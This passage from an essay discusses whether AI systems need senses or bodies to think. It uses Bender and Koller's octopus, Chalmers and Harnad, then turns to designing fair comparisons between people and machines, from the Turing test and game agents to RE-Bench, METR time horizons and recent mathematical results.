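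There is no known case of a person developing intelligence without any senses. Chalmers (2024) notes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that Helen Keller, the deafblind author sometimes cited as an example, had touch, taste and smell, and lost her sight and hearing only after birth. He thinks a human born without any working senses would very probably never learn to think.

If he is right, that is a fact about how human brains develop. Language models develop differently, by adjusting numbers to fit text written by people who have bodies. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that the models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because people have already supplied whatever grounding there is. On this account, a model can learn without a body, though the people who supplied the grounding needed one. The engineer similarly learned about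 electrons by reading about experiments that other people did.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that a system can't learn what words mean from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. What the speaker communicates is always about something outside language, even if it is something abstract like a bank account. A system trained only on form (marks, sounds or bytes) never observes what speakers are communicating, so they argue that it can't learn the relation.

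"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates that speaker.

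The octopus handles small talk well. Then the remaining speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it works once built. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it can't build the catapult, and it falls back on a phrase that has worked before, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases the speaker, who has some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller gave much the same problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it generated the response "You're not going to get away with this!"

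Any leading model would now give sensible advice about the bear. The story combines two abilities, recognising a thing and reasoning about it. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but that doesn't mean it couldn't give good advice about coconuts. A person who had read a lot about bears, wood and leverage could help the woman on the island without being able to tell a bear from a large dog.

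Bender and Koller reply that more text wouldn't help, because people keep having new things to communicate and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. They assume that memorising is the only alternative to learning meaning. A system that has worked out the rules of addition from examples can do sums it has never seen, and one might similarly work out from text how heavy objects behave.

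They also point to studies of children. Babies learning English pick up the distinctive sounds of Mandarin from playing briefly with a Mandarin speaker but not from television, and toddlers learn a word from someone who is attending to the same object but not from a voice behind a screen. These findings are good evidence that people learn language through shared attention, but weak evidence about machines, which learn differently and from far more words than a child hears.

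The octopus also differs from a language model in having a body. It has spent its life moving things about on the seabed and lacks only a link between that experience and English words, so it is more like Harnad's learner of a second language than his learner of a first. A text-only model has no experience of its own to link words to, but it was trained on physics textbooks and repair manuals, while the octopus has only two people's messages to learn from.

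Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer programs paired with their correct outputs. Many current models have been trained on data of this kind or on people's ratings of their answers. So even if the octopus argument is sound, it doesn't apply directly to these models.

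One of Bender and Koller's replies makes their conclusion hard to test. They consider translation software trained on separate texts in two languages, with no paired translations. They write that if it became as accurate as software trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might only mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same reply could be made if a system succeeded at their catapult and bear examples. The more tasks a system can do without understanding, the harder it is to predict its failures from its lack of understanding.

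### Thinking without senses

Chalmers argues against the claim that a being can think only if it has had senses. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that has never had senses or even mental images. It might think only about arithmetic and prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. This description seems consistent, so Chalmers concludes that such a being is possible unless someone finds a hidden obstacle.

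Chalmers then considers the view, held by some psychologists, that all concepts are partly made of sensory material, which would be an obstacle to thought in a system without senses. The evidence supports this view for a concept such as red, but for abstract subjects such as mathematics it favours representations that aren't tied to any particular sense. Other theories hold that thought depends on the body, movement or tools. Chalmers finds this plausible for some thinking, but much less plausible for all of it.

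The argument's weak point is the step from what we can imagine to what is possible. Until November 2026, mathematicians could imagine the invariant subspace problem coming out either way, though one of those outcomes was impossible all along. Chalmers himself says that his arguments are far from conclusive and that someone may yet discover an obstacle. For now, though, anyone who thinks an obstacle exists has to identify it.

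A pure thinker couldn't fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", or know how to ride a bicycle. It also couldn't think about Barack Obama in particular, because nothing would connect it to him. Chalmers then adds the ability to read and write, which makes the being much more like a language model. It can then think about Obama, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to him. People think about Aristotle in the same way. The being's concept of red would still be incomplete, and presumably so would its concept of the grinding sound of a worn bearing, though it could know the sound's pitch and cause.

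Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think. He claims only that their lack of senses is no proof that they can't.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, keep the demand for grounding but drop the body. Their definitions do much of the work:

- An agent senses and acts continuously in an environment, which can be entirely digital.
- Grounding gives symbols consistent values based on things that exist outside the symbols.
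- Embodiment is spatial presence in the physical world. A program on a server doesn't count, because the same computation could run on other hardware.
- An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience.

An agent without a body could be intelligent, because none of four abilities (prediction, motivation, understanding causes, and learning from experience) requires physical presence. Prediction doesn't even need grounding, a connection between symbols and the world, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone. Motivation does need grounding, because an agent has to rank some situations as better than others, and patterns among symbols don't provide a ranking. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes. Learning from experience needs a ranking and a way to improve, and programs have learned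 chess and Go by trial and error without a body.

This is a good argument that a body isn't necessary, for anyone who accepts that the four abilities are enough for intelligence. Ma and Narayanan check them against five published definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. The other half of their title is less secure, because showing that these abilities are enough for intelligence doesn't show that they are necessary. They add that prediction alone can't satisfy any of the five definitions, but they may underestimate it, since a program that could reliably predict what a great mathematician would write next would produce great mathematics.

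Ma and Narayanan illustrate their view with a model that earns money online by selling code. A cooperative person follows its instructions, transferring money and proving to websites that a human is present. The model does all the thinking but relies on the person's body and bank account, so the example is about intelligence without a body of its own.

They concede that physical intuition may be an exception. They argue that an AI system could in theory learn it from images and sound, but that having a body would make learning it far more efficient and may be the only practical way.

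### What models represent about the physical world

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) presents evidence that embeddings made from different kinds of data share a common structure. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or an image, and items with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The paper suggests, but does not claim to prove, that the right patterns of words occurring together, caused in the right way, may be enough for grounding, the connection between words and the things they refer to. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) disagrees. It judges that in systems documented up to early 2026, neither training on images nor letting models look up documents had closed the gap between words and things.

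These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a system can have the right structure without knowing how it corresponds to the world. Suppose you know the distances between all the towns in a flat country but not where any of them are. You can draw an accurate map, but it might be upside down or mirror-reversed, and you couldn't use it to walk anywhere. Once you learn the positions of three towns that don't lie in a straight line, you can work out where all the others are.

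Earlier research suggests that text can supply much of such a map. Ma and Narayanan cite 2024 work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models represent space and time linearly, so a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers can estimate where a place is or when something happened. Chalmers describes studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained on text arranged colours and directions in nearly the same pattern as models that had also received images. He adds that text-trained models have proved surprisingly easy to adapt to controlling a body, with only brief further training. If so, a little sensing may be enough to connect much of language to the world.

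The evidence is thinner for knowledge of how objects behave. A model may correctly state where Lyon is but be poor at predicting what will happen when somebody loosens the third bolt on a pump casing. The ability profiles described earlier are weaker on object permanence than on general knowledge, roughly as one would expect of systems trained mostly on text. However, a lack of practice at moving things isn't the only possible cause. Ma and Narayanan point to AI systems without bodies that learned physical concepts such as gravity purely from visual input.

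### Facts, feelings and the word "intelligence"

In October, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found the field still deeply divided over whether language models understand what they read and write. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) avoids the word "understanding" because it leads to merely verbal disputes. One way to detect such a dispute is to ask what each side expects a model to do.

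Some of the disagreements lead to different predictions. If Glenberg and Jones are right, models without bodies should keep failing on objects with surprising uses, however much text they are trained on. Chalmers predicts that a powerful model trained on images as well as text won't answer written questions better than a text-only model given the same information in words. He notes that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 scored very similarly on standard exams, although that wasn't a controlled test. Researchers could also test whether practice with a robot body lets a model learn physical intuition from less data, as Ma and Narayanan expect.

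Other disagreements would remain whatever the results. Suppose a text-only model correctly answered a thousand new questions about maps, thermoses and light bulbs. One philosopher might say it understood the words, and another that it had only learned how they relate to each other. If both expected it to get the next thousand right, they would be disagreeing about what "understand" means. *Understanding AI* (2024) holds that language models already understand language "in an elementary sense", which is compatible with saying they don't understand it as people do.

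Harnad also holds that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that ChatGPT has no feelings. Whether a machine feels anything is a question of fact, but no known test of behaviour can answer it. None of the definitions of intelligence used to compare machines with people depends on the answer.

"Intelligence", like "understanding", can be defined in different ways. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) list embodiment among the ingredients of the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, and count its absence among the few remaining limitations of chatbots. This is a claim about what such work requires, so a machine without a body could refute it by producing some. If intelligence is instead defined as requiring a body, nothing a machine produces could refute the claim that it needs one. But calling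 the model unintelligent would then only mean that it has no body, which gives the waterworks no reason to doubt the model's diagnosis.

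## How to design a fair comparison between people and machines

At the very beginning of AI research, Alan Turing proposed hiding the bodies of people and machines from the judge so that physical differences would not affect the comparison. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts from a party game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. All three communicate by teleprinter, a kind of remote typewriter, so the interrogator cannot identify anyone by voice. Turing then replaces the man with a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

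Turing wanted "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual abilities. He didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty contest, or a person for losing a race against an aeroplane. Contestants in his test may boast about their strength, but the interrogator can't ask for a demonstration.

Hiding the players' bodies didn't make Turing's imitation game even, because the machine has to imitate a person, while nobody has to imitate a machine. Turing admitted that a man who tried would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. In one of the sample dialogues, a contestant asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about 30 seconds and then answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. A machine built to win might have to make such mistakes on purpose. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it needn't trouble us if a machine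 could play well. Winning would therefore be evidence of ability, but a machine might lose only because it thinks differently from people.

Researchers still disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, considers the question badly formed because there are many Turing-like tests, with different judges and rules. A casual user having a friendly chat may accept a model that an AI expert, probing for weaknesses, would reject. Many versions also leave out the human contestant, so they don't show how often the judge would have mistaken a person for a machine. Rapaport thinks judges then compare the model with an imagined person, who is ordinary if the judge is a casual user and close to ideal if the judge is an expert.

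Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, objects that people do much more than exchange messages, such as recognising, handling and describing real things. He agrees that a candidate's looks shouldn't count, but thinks its physical abilities should, so the candidate has to be a robot. To pass his Total Turing Test, it must do everything people can do in the real world, in a way that a person couldn't distinguish from a human's. In *Minds, Machines and Turing*, he later ranked this test above tests of fragments of human ability and of text-only conversation, but below tests that require matching internal workings.

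One of Harnad's reasons is that words need grounding in things. Another is that a partial test is too easy to pass in the wrong way, just as endless false laws of motion would fit a few movements of a few objects. That is a good reason for someone who wants to explain how minds work, but it is less helpful for comparing the model at the waterworks with the engineer. A model without hands would fail a full test for a reason everybody knew beforehand, and so would a paralysed person. Harnad responds to the similar case of blind people by saying that researchers should explain the normal case first, but a tester often has to judge an unusual one.

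### Competence and performance

Psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to compare minds that can't respond in the same ways. They use a distinction introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky between competence, which is what an agent knows or can work out, and performance, which is what it shows in its behaviour under given constraints. A fluent speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses probably knows the grammar but can't hold enough of the sentence in memory.

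Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who compare humans with machines also need to distinguish performance from competence. The paper describes one case in which accommodating a constraint revealed a hidden competence and another in which it confirmed that the competence was missing.

Babies have some understanding of gravity, even though they drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. They drop them because they have poor control of their hands, so psychologists looked for a test that didn't involve hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them.

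Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak English, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the rules for building complex sentences. Because the difference remained even when he didn't need to speak, it was more likely to be a difference in competence.

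Nim's failure makes it more likely that he lacked the competence being tested, but does not prove it. He was only one chimpanzee, and someone could always blame another obstacle, such as boredom or poor teaching. People can make the same excuse for any machine that fails any test. A sensible tester therefore names the suspected constraint in advance, removes it and repeats the test. If the machine still fails, anyone who still thinks it has the competence has to say what else is hiding it.

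### Firestone's three rules

One of three rules Firestone draws from research on image-recognition networks is to place human-like limits on machines. A network receives the exact value of every pixel, whereas a person looks at a screen through imperfect eyes. This weakens what many took as proof that machines see quite differently from us, the finding that changing a picture of a cat in ways too small for people to see could make a network call it a dog. Elsayed and colleagues fitted networks with a model of the human retina and then looked for changes that still fooled them. The changes that worked added visibly doglike features, and people who saw the pictures briefly also called them dogs.

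Another rule is to limit people in the ways the machine is limited. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". A person would describe the bars and swirls, but these networks can only choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, people's choices matched the network's more often than expected by chance. This removes one reason for thinking that people and networks see the patterns differently, though it doesn't show that they see them alike.

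Firestone's remaining rule is to give people and machines tasks suited to each, which sometimes means using different materials. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but they suddenly fail if the piece shrinks slightly more. Networks seemed to get worse gradually when tested on pieces that experimenters had found by testing people. When Funke and colleagues used pieces selected for the network, its performance also dropped suddenly.

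One difference remained after all this. Nine networks learned to judge whether one shape was inside another or touching it, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People did better, so human limits couldn't explain the gap. The available answers couldn't explain it either, since people and networks chose between the same two. Firestone concludes that the difference was deep. The networks were old, so the finding can't be applied to current models, but the reasoning behind it still works.

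### Standards that favour people

Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, warns against comparing machines with an idealized picture of people. He uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of defining an ability by the human version of it and then exaggerating how well humans do. Researchers have made this mistake with animals. In some experiments comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on the lap of someone they knew, while the chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas. Researchers overlooked the difference because they assumed that human performance couldn't depend on such conditions.

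Buckner applies this to the complaint that networks need far more examples than people do. He suggests counting an infant's ten minutes with a new toy as tens of thousands of examples rather than one. Human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 images per second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, and the brain replays memories during sleep. The figure is debatable, because successive views of one toy are nearly identical. Even counted this way, some machines still use far more examples than people do. The Go program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, some 2,000 times as many as its opponent Lee Sedol could have played in his life.

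A fair comparison requires measuring people's performance too. The engineer spent an afternoon on the wrong part of the pump, so a waterworks that rejects the model for one wrong diagnosis in twenty should first find out how often engineers are wrong.

Language models raise two further kinds of problem, according to Millière and Rathkopf (2024) in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. One is "auxiliary oversight", which means treating every failure as a sign of missing competence when something incidental may have caused it. They point out that researchers readily suspect a model's successes, as they would those of a student who might have cheated, but seldom give its failures the benefit of the doubt, as they would a nervous student's.

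Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences, but they had given only the people instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts to make up for this, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than any the people had seen.

Testers can't always tell which demands of a task are incidental to the ability they want to measure. Models did well on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which those models did badly without a tool. Both explanations could fit the scores. A tester should supply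 the counting tool to measure analogy, but not to find out whether a model can solve such puzzles unaided.

"Mechanistic chauvinism" is dismissing a machine's success because the machine achieved it differently from how a human would. Millière and Rathkopf think, for example, that a model that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if its method barely resembles ours.

### Four designs and what each one estimates

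No single set-up is fair for every purpose. The main choices, applied to the waterworks, are these:

| Design | At the waterworks | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The same narrow channel for both | Model and engineer read the same typed report and type a diagnosis | How well each reasons from that information |
| The machine held to human speed and senses | The model hears the pump only as well as the engineer can, and answers no faster | How much of the machine's lead comes from speed or sharper senses |
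| The person held to the machine's interface | The engineer works from the raw sensor log and picks a fault from the machine's list of codes | How much of the gap comes from the machine's form of input and output |
| Each side with its own best tools | The engineer has a van, a telephone and a catalogue, and the model has a search tool and a willing reader | Which would get the job done, and at what cost |

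Giving the person and the machine the same narrow channel comes closest to Turing's game, and it meets Chollet's condition that both sides can attempt the same tasks. But it isn't neutral, because an engineer who diagnoses pumps by ear may be poor at diagnosing them from a written description, while text is the model's usual medium. Restricting the person to an interface built for machines disadvantages them even more, so it makes sense mainly when somebody suspects that the interface is causing the machine's odd behaviour, as with the crossword puzzles.

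Two designs are often much more informative than one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the engineer correctly diagnoses 90% of faults on site but only 65% from typed reports, and the model gets 80% from the same reports. The engineer does better than the model when each uses its own tools, but worse when both use text. The two tests together also show that being at the pump raises the engineer's accuracy by 25 percentage points, which neither could have shown alone.

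### StarCraft and Dota

Much of the public argument about fair limits concerned the video games StarCraft II, in which players build bases and command armies in real time, and Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight each other. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) recounts the matches up to April 2019.

Google DeepMind's agent AlphaStar beat two StarCraft professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches. It could observe the whole map at once, except for areas that the game hides from every player. A person sees only the part of the map under the camera and has to keep moving the camera to see the rest. DeepMind then made AlphaStar move a camera too, and it lost a live match to MaNa. This is weak evidence that the wider view won the earlier games, because it was one match against a player who had already faced AlphaStar. According to *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón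 and colleagues, 2021), the agent later reached grandmaster level.

The main complaint about AlphaStar was that it controlled many units at once more efficiently than a person could. Limits on the rate of actions are meant to address this. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) cites the AlphaStar project for proposals to limit both action rate and reaction time.

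OpenAI's Dota agents beat a leading professional in a restricted one-against-one game in 2017. The following year they beat a team of strong semi-professionals and lost to professionals. In April 2019 they defeated OG, the world champions. OpenAI then let the public play against the agents for four days. They won 99.4% of competitive games, although one team beat them ten times in a row.

Critics objected to the interface, which gave the agents the health and attack strength of every visible unit as data, while a person has to click on the units one by one. The agents could also name an ability and a target directly, while a person needs several key presses and an imprecise mouse movement. A Motherboard article called these advantages "basically cheating" and noted that tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice.

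Matching people and machines on one measure, such as reaction time, doesn't make their interfaces equal. OpenAI had given the agents a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly a person's, yet the researcher Mike Cook saw them interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. One likely reason is that a person still has to find the target and move a hand after reacting.

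OpenAI also simplified the game at first by limiting the choice of characters, removing a powerful monster that teams often fight over, and giving each player an indestructible courier. It dropped most of these restrictions after complaints, but still limited the choice of characters in the match against OG.

Human-like limits have drawbacks. Huang and colleagues point out that cameras and keyboard shortcuts exist to help people with narrow vision and two hands, so forcing a machine to use them can be an artificial handicap. Świechowski and Ślęzak warn that game characters often become incompetent once designers take away their precise calculations. Whether the handicap is justified depends on the test's purpose. Testers should slow the machine down if they want to find the better strategist, but leave it unrestricted if they want to know what it could do to an opponent.

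Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a contest can be unfair: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology (only people get tired or frightened) and common sense. They conclude that only a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood person could compete with people completely fairly. That seems right, but most comparisons don't need complete fairness. An inequality matters if it could explain the result. AlphaGo relied on a person to place its stones, for example, but giving it a robot arm would hardly have made the match fairer.

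### Time, attempts, money and people

Even with matched interfaces, a comparison can be unfair if one side has more of something else, such as time. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI system's scores with those of contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics. The contestants had five hours a day for three problems, while the AI gave one response per run. The paper discloses this difference and reports two human standards, the average contestant and the average gold medallist. Gold medallists are roughly the top twelfth, so a system could easily score above the average contestant but below the average gold medallist.

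Extra time can greatly raise a score. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write tasks for training another model and must make them suitably difficult. An agent using the model Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. The longer budget let it test its drafts on the other model and adjust them, which it could not have replaced with more reasoning. A tester who had stopped at 45 minutes might have concluded that the agent lacked the skill.

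Giving both sides the same time doesn't ensure that both use it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long runs in which agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours early. An agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but these agents didn't act as though they could. Some testers therefore prompt an agent to continue whenever it stops early. They should report these prompts, because they are a form of help, as they would be if a supervisor gave them to a person.

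A fair comparison reports speed and success separately. On *EpiBench* (2026), a test of research tasks, experts with doctorates took 39 hours, while various models took between 7 and 26 hours but were far less successful. Reporting only that the models were faster than the experts would be misleading.

The number of attempts matters just as much. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The higher figure is relevant when there is a way to pick out the correct answer, such as a proof checker in mathematics. It isn't relevant to a village that has ten different diagnoses and money for only one repair, because the village can't try each repair to find out which diagnosis is right.

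Cost is harder to match, because people and machines incur it at different times. Huang and colleagues report that AlphaStar's training took 44 days on 3,072 cores of specialised AI chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores. Counting only the electricity for one match would understate the machine's cost, but comparing the cost of all its training with one person's wage for an afternoon would be equally unfair. A useful report gives the cost of preparing each side and the cost of each further task.

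People also need a reason to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* likens a weak human baseline to a badly prompted model, since either can hide what the test is meant to measure. It suggests giving people more time, suitable tools and strong incentives such as money. Instructions also affect which results are informative. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) asked people to reach a set score on some tasks and to score as high as possible in eight hours on others. Someone aiming for a set score can stop once they reach it, so the time they take is informative but their final score is much less so.

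### When the winner depends on the time allowed

RE-Bench, launched in 2024, gives people and AI agents the same open-ended problems in AI research engineering, such as writing fast programs for graphics chips. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that the best AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the AI when both had 32 hours.

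The ranking changed somewhere between the two budgets, so neither "AI beats experts" nor "experts beat AI" is a correct summary. A tester who reported only one budget would have decided the winner by choosing that budget. A company that needed a rough solution within a few hours would have preferred the AI, while one with several days to spare would have preferred the experts.

*PaperBench* (2025), where the task is to reproduce published AI research, found a similar pattern. OpenAI's model o1 was ahead of people early on, but they overtook it after 24 hours. The model wrote a lot of code in the first hour, and its score mostly levelled off after that. The people started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. A two-hour limit can therefore give a person much less working time than a machine.

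Each person in RE-Bench worked on a problem for at most eight hours, so the 32-hour budget covers several attempts and doesn't show what one expert would achieve in four days. People could also use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* acknowledges. The result therefore partly compares AI with people helped by AI.

These crossovers occurred with models from 2024 and early 2025. Later agents don't necessarily level off after an hour. Kimi K3, for example, improved between 45 and 180 minutes, so people may no longer take the lead at the same point. However, agents still sometimes stopped early as of July 2026. Plotting each side's score against time remains the best way to report the comparison, because results from a single time budget don't show whether either side is still improving.

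### What a review of human baselines found

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, examined how well researchers measure human performance for comparison with AI. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to derive recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They then made these into a checklist and applied it to 115 baselines used in evaluating AI models.

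Researchers often describe models as "super-human", but Wei and colleagues judge that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. The audit in *HumanVQA* similarly found that reports hardly ever stated a time limit for the human participants.

A missing detail doesn't prove that an experiment was bad, since the researchers may have paid their participants well and not mentioned it. But the reader can't tell, and the comparison could be biased in either direction. Unpaid volunteers in a hurry make a model look better than it is, while carefully selected specialists can make it look worse than most people when it isn't.

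### A form for stating a comparison

Anyone reporting a comparison should state who took part, what channel and budget each side had, what each side scored and what follows from the results. *AppSci-Bench*, published in November 2026, is a good study to try this on. Its tasks require building an AI agent that meets a business user's needs.

| Item | *AppSci-Bench* |
|---|---|
| Who | Two people per task, excluding the task's authors, against an agent that used the model Claude Opus 4.8 |
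| Channel | Each side could question a simulated business user, work in the task's development environment and submit a finished product. The people could also use an AI coding assistant, which ran on the same model |
| Budget | A flexible four-hour limit for the people, with other conditions matched as closely as practicable. One attempt per person, against the average of three successful builds by the agent |
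| Score | The agent was below the better human attempt on most tasks, and at or below both attempts on three. Neither side was consistently ahead |
| Inference | On these tasks, the agent did about as well as a person working with a similar AI. The study gives no estimate for people without AI |

Filling in the budget line affects how we read the score. Suppose the people and the agent were equally good, and their scores followed the same bell curve from one attempt to the next. The better of two human attempts would then beat the average of three agent builds about 71% of the time. So even if the agent were as good as the people, we should expect it to trail the better person on most tasks, roughly as it did. Counting only successful builds favors the agent, because it leaves out any attempts that failed to produce a working product.

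## How AI systems compare with people as their means of action widen

A language model needs only text to prove a theorem, but it needs a mouse and keyboard to use most office software and a robot to fetch butter. By late 2026, AI systems had answered questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for generations. In a well-known butter-fetching test from 2025, people did far better than AI systems. The results between these extremes don't fit well with the idea that AI systems fall further behind people with each extra means of action a task requires.

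### Text alone

In July 2026, before Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, Alpöge used the public model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which move points according to formulas built from addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$, and the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2, y)$ undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point, and for the first map above it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if a polynomial map's determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map undoes it. Alpöge and the model found a map of three-dimensional space that has a nonzero constant determinant but can't be undone, as The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains.

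Checking such an example is much easier than finding it. Algebra software can compute the determinant, and two points that the map sends to the same place are enough to show that it has no inverse. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, the check was complete by the next morning in London.

Nobody ran these comparisons as experiments. The human standard is what mathematicians had achieved since 1939 with libraries, computers and one another's help. They hadn't found the answer, even though they had far wider means of action than it required.

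We can't learn how often models fail from news of the problems they solve, though Anthropic did publish Claude's unsuccessful attempt at the Riemann hypothesis in August. Testing a model on a fixed set of problems gives a success rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written by mathematicians, but this score isn't a comparison with people who took the same test.

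People can also help a model through text. During a failed attempt to settle the Riemann hypothesis, Claude improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy it. According to Anthropic, Claude was sceptical of its finding at first and reached the result after some encouraging prompts.

The amount of computing used to find a proof is harder to judge than the proof's length. Claude found the invariant subspace counterexample nine days after reading the construction OpenAI had published, but a company can run one copy of a model or thousands in that time, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether the model or the mathematicians spent more effort.

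### Running code

A model that can run code can test its ideas as it goes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how capable such models are by their 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and affordances as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which has the form

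$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the horizon and $\beta$ says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an invented $\beta$ of 0.7, an agent would succeed at 67% of tasks half as long as its horizon and 33% of tasks twice as long. To succeed 80% of the time, it would need tasks about a quarter as long as its horizon.

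A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, and they can still fail at tasks shorter than their horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at roughly a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

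Time horizons grew quickly in 2026. In January, the longest METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

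The exact time horizons are much less certain than their growth rate. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some experts can't finish. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

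Difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 2-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

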